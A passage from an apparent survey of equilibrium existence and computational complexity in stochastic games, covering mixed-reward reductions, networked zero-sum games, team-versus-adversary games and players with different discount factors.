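If some players have positive rewards and others negative ones, a pure equilibrium may not exist. In a small version of a construction by Jin and colleagues, only two players, Plus and Minus, have rewards and a choice of actions. Plus gets 1 at each visit to their own state, and Minus gets −1 at each visit to theirs. From their own state, each can cross to the other's state or take a private loop that returns after three steps, passing through states owned by the other players. The table gives each player's payoff from their own state for γ = 1/2.

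| Plus, Minus | Plus gets | Minus gets | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross, cross | 4/3 | −4/3 | Minus, to "loop" (−8/7) |
| cross, loop | 1 | −8/7 | Plus, to "loop" (8/7) |
| loop, loop | 8/7 | −8/7 | Minus, to "cross" (−1) |
| loop, cross | 8/7 | −1 | Plus, to "cross" (4/3) |

Plus wants to be in a short loop with Minus, and Minus wants to escape it. In the only stationary equilibrium, each crosses with probability 7/15.

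Jin and colleagues use this instability to prove that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard. For a graph with k points, they create one Plus–Minus pair per point. A Minus player can also move to the Plus player of any point that the graph allows next. The private loops take 2k−1 steps for a Minus player and 2k+2 for a Plus player. A round trip through all k points takes 2k steps, which is long enough for every Minus player and short enough for every Plus player. A trip that misses a point takes at most 2k−2 steps, so the Minus players on it leave for their private loops, and the pairs start to chase each other as in the table. Extra detours for the Plus players rule out the remaining profiles. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

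A mixed stationary equilibrium always exists by Fink's theorem. Jin and colleagues left open whether an algorithm can find one in polynomial time when some rewards are positive and others are negative.

### Several players on a network

With three or more players, requiring all rewards to add up to zero does not by itself make pure equilibria easier to find. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who has no choices and whose reward is minus the sum of the other two players' rewards. Researchers have therefore studied games in which rewards also split into payoffs between pairs of players. In a network game, linked players play a two-player game with each other at each state, and each player's reward is the sum of their payoffs over their links.

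Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, require action values, which include future payoffs, to split in the same way. With more than two players, only those linked to all the others can then influence the next state. Turn-based games can satisfy this condition.

They show that how hard these games are depends on the shape of the network. If it contains a triangle or a path of three links, finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard for γ = 1/2. The only connected networks that contain neither are stars, in which the only links join one hub to every other node.

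The proof for triangles adds the passive third player to a two-player turn-based game. At a state where player 2 chooses, player 2 gives player 1 its original reward, and player 3 gives player 2 that same amount plus player 2's original reward. Players 1 and 2 have the same incentives as before, but every reward is now a transfer between two players. Applying this to the game of Zinkevich and colleagues gives a three-player, turn-based, pairwise zero-sum game with no pure stationary equilibrium. When player 1 sends, for example, player 3 loses 3.

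In a star with at least three players, only the hub influences the next state, so if the players take turns, each of the others picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The hub then faces a Markov decision process, so a pure stationary equilibrium exists and one linear program finds it. If the players move simultaneously, they may have to mix, but value iteration is still a contraction and finds a stationary equilibrium efficiently for a fixed γ. Park and colleagues also prove that players in a star learn an equilibrium through fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly responds to the average of the others' past actions, provided play keeps returning to every state.

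If strategies may depend on time, the shape of the network no longer matters, because backward induction finds approximate pure equilibria in all turn-based games, even general-sum ones. For games in which several players' choices affect the payments at once, Kalogiannis and Panageas (2023), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*, allow a different network at each state but require that a single player determines the next state. They show that if each player independently randomises with the same frequencies as in a coarse correlated equilibrium, the result is a Nash equilibrium. Efficient algorithms for finding coarse correlated equilibria therefore also find Nash equilibria in these games.

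This fails when two players jointly determine the next state. In a two-round example by Kalogiannis and Panageas, two players can each grab 1/20 in each round, but if both grab in the first round, each loses 1/2 in the second. A third player, who makes no choices, balances the payments. If a mediator picks one of the two at random to grab in each round, each has an expected total payoff of 1/20. If each instead tosses their own coin to decide whether to grab, the expected payoff is −13/160, and each would do better never to grab.

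*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) gives a learning procedure for games that last a fixed number of steps. The players' current strategies, and not only the averages of their past strategies, approach an equilibrium.

### A team against one adversary

Suppose several players share the same reward and a single adversary loses whatever the team gains. In a turn-based game, we can treat the team as one player, which gives a two-player zero-sum game. Both sides therefore have pure stationary optimal strategies, and the algorithm of November 2026 finds them in polynomial time for every γ. The team members can carry out their strategy separately because a pure strategy has no random choices to coordinate.

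Simultaneous moves make this harder, because the team may need to randomise and its members can't coordinate their random choices. Even in single-round games, finding an equilibrium between a team and one adversary is CLS-complete if the allowed error is exponentially small, according to *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026). CLS contains the problems in PPAD that one can also solve by repeatedly improving a score, possibly in exponentially many steps. When a larger error is allowed, an efficient algorithm that Kalogiannis and five co-authors published in 2022 works, including for games with many states.

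### Zero-sum rewards with different discount factors

If Max and Min discount differently, the game is no longer zero-sum, even though Min still pays every reward to Max. Suppose Max has discount factor 0.9 and Min has 0.5. Both then prefer a payment of 15 two steps from now to a payment of 10 now, because the present value of the later payment is a gain of 12.15 for Max and a loss of only 3.75 for Min.

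A pure stationary equilibrium may still exist. In the game with states A and B from the first section, each player's better action depends only on whether their own discount factor is above 0.4. If Max's factor is 0.9 and Min's is 0.2, "gamble" and "delay" form an equilibrium, although this pair is never optimal when the players share a discount factor.

A similar game with different numbers has no pure stationary equilibrium. At A, Max can stay and receive 5 or go to B and receive 0. At B, Min can pay 10 and return to A, or pay 7 and stay at B. The discount factors are 0.9 for Max and 0.5 for Min.

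| Pair | Max gets from A, B | Min loses from A, B | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay, pay | 50, 55 | 10, 15 | Min, to "delay" (loses 14 from B) |
| stay, delay | 50, 70 | 10, 14 | Max, to "go" (63 from A) |
| go, delay | 63, 70 | 7, 14 | Min, to "pay" (loses 13.3 from B) |
| go, pay | 47.4, 52.6 | 6.7, 13.3 | Max, to "stay" (50 from A) |

In the only stationary equilibrium from both states, Max plays "go" with probability 1/2 and Min plays "pay" with probability 13/18. If both players used 0.9, the optimal actions would be "stay" and "pay". If both used 0.5, they would be "stay" and "delay".

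The complexity of finding a stationary equilibrium in such games appears to be unknown. Hansen and Nie's proof that the two-player problem is in PPAD updates each player's payoffs separately, so it still works if each update uses that player's own factor. The known hardness proofs don't apply, because they rely on choosing the two players' rewards independently.

If strategies can use memory, the threat construction still gives a pure equilibrium in polynomial time, provided each player's zero-sum game uses that player's own discount factor. In the example, Max stays and Min delays, but if Max ever goes to B, Min pays on every visit from then on. Going once and then staying would give Max 0.9 × 55 = 49.5, less than the 50 from always staying.

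Different discount factors don't disrupt an equilibrium when the players who discount differently can't influence the next state. *A stochastic game framework for patrolling a border* (2022) studies a game between one patroller and several smugglers. Any equilibrium for a common discount factor remains an equilibrium if the smugglers' factors change, as long as the patroller's stays the same.

Discount factors may also vary from state to state if both players share them. The contraction proof still works, as it does for the varying stopping probabilities in Shapley's original model, so a turn-based game keeps its pure stationary solution. *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (Feng and Guo, 2026) uses a contraction argument of this kind for games in which either player can also stop the play and rewards may be unbounded.
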